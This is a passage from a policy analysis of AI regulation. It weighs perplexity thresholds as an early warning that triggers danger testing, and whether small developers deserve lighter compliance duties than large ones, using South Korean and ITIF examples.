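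Kaplan's last and most serious point is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at breaking into networks without making it any better at predicting text. A developer close to its perplexity limit would therefore have a reason to use its remaining compute for this kind of training, which the limit does not measure. Using perplexity to compare models with people is also awkward. Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models beat humans at predicting the next piece of text, though those models could do very few human jobs.

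Perplexity could still serve as an early warning. If a model in training predicts text much better than any earlier one, its developer could be required to pause and test it for specific dangers, such as hacking and help with pathogens. The results of those tests, rather than the perplexity score, should determine which safeguards the model needs. Someone other than the developer would also have to judge whether the safeguards were "adequate", a term that has caused problems in almost every law on the subject.

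### Sparing small developers or covering every dangerous model

The best argument for lighter duties on small developers is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $5 million a year. That would be 2.5% of B's revenue but only 0.01% of C's. Heavy duties could drive companies like B out of the market and leave frontier AI to a few very large companies, which have more influence over regulators. Lighter duties on B would also let officials spend more of their limited time on C, whose models probably reach far more people.

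*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the US technology policy think tank ITIF, opposes any use of compute thresholds, calling them blunt, and prefers oversight of how systems perform to reporting on process. This approach would spare harmless large models as well as small companies. But officials cannot judge a model's performance until somebody has tested it, so they would still need a simple rule to decide which models to test first.

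The argument for covering any dangerous model is that victims are no better off if the company that harmed them was small. Small developers may also be riskier in some ways. They can rarely afford the best protection against theft, and the threat of a lawsuit deters them less. A small developer such as B could not pay for a disaster that caused $10 billion in damage. It would go bankrupt, and most of the loss would fall on other people.

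This argument is stronger for safeguards, and the argument about cost is stronger for paperwork. A law could let B file a shorter framework and skip some routine reports, but hold it to the same limits as C if tests show that its model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Governments could also pay part of the cost. The Ministry of Science and ICT planned to help companies pay for verification and certification, and the same approach would work for red-teaming. If the government tested B's model for free, B could no longer argue that it was too small to find out whether the model was dangerous.
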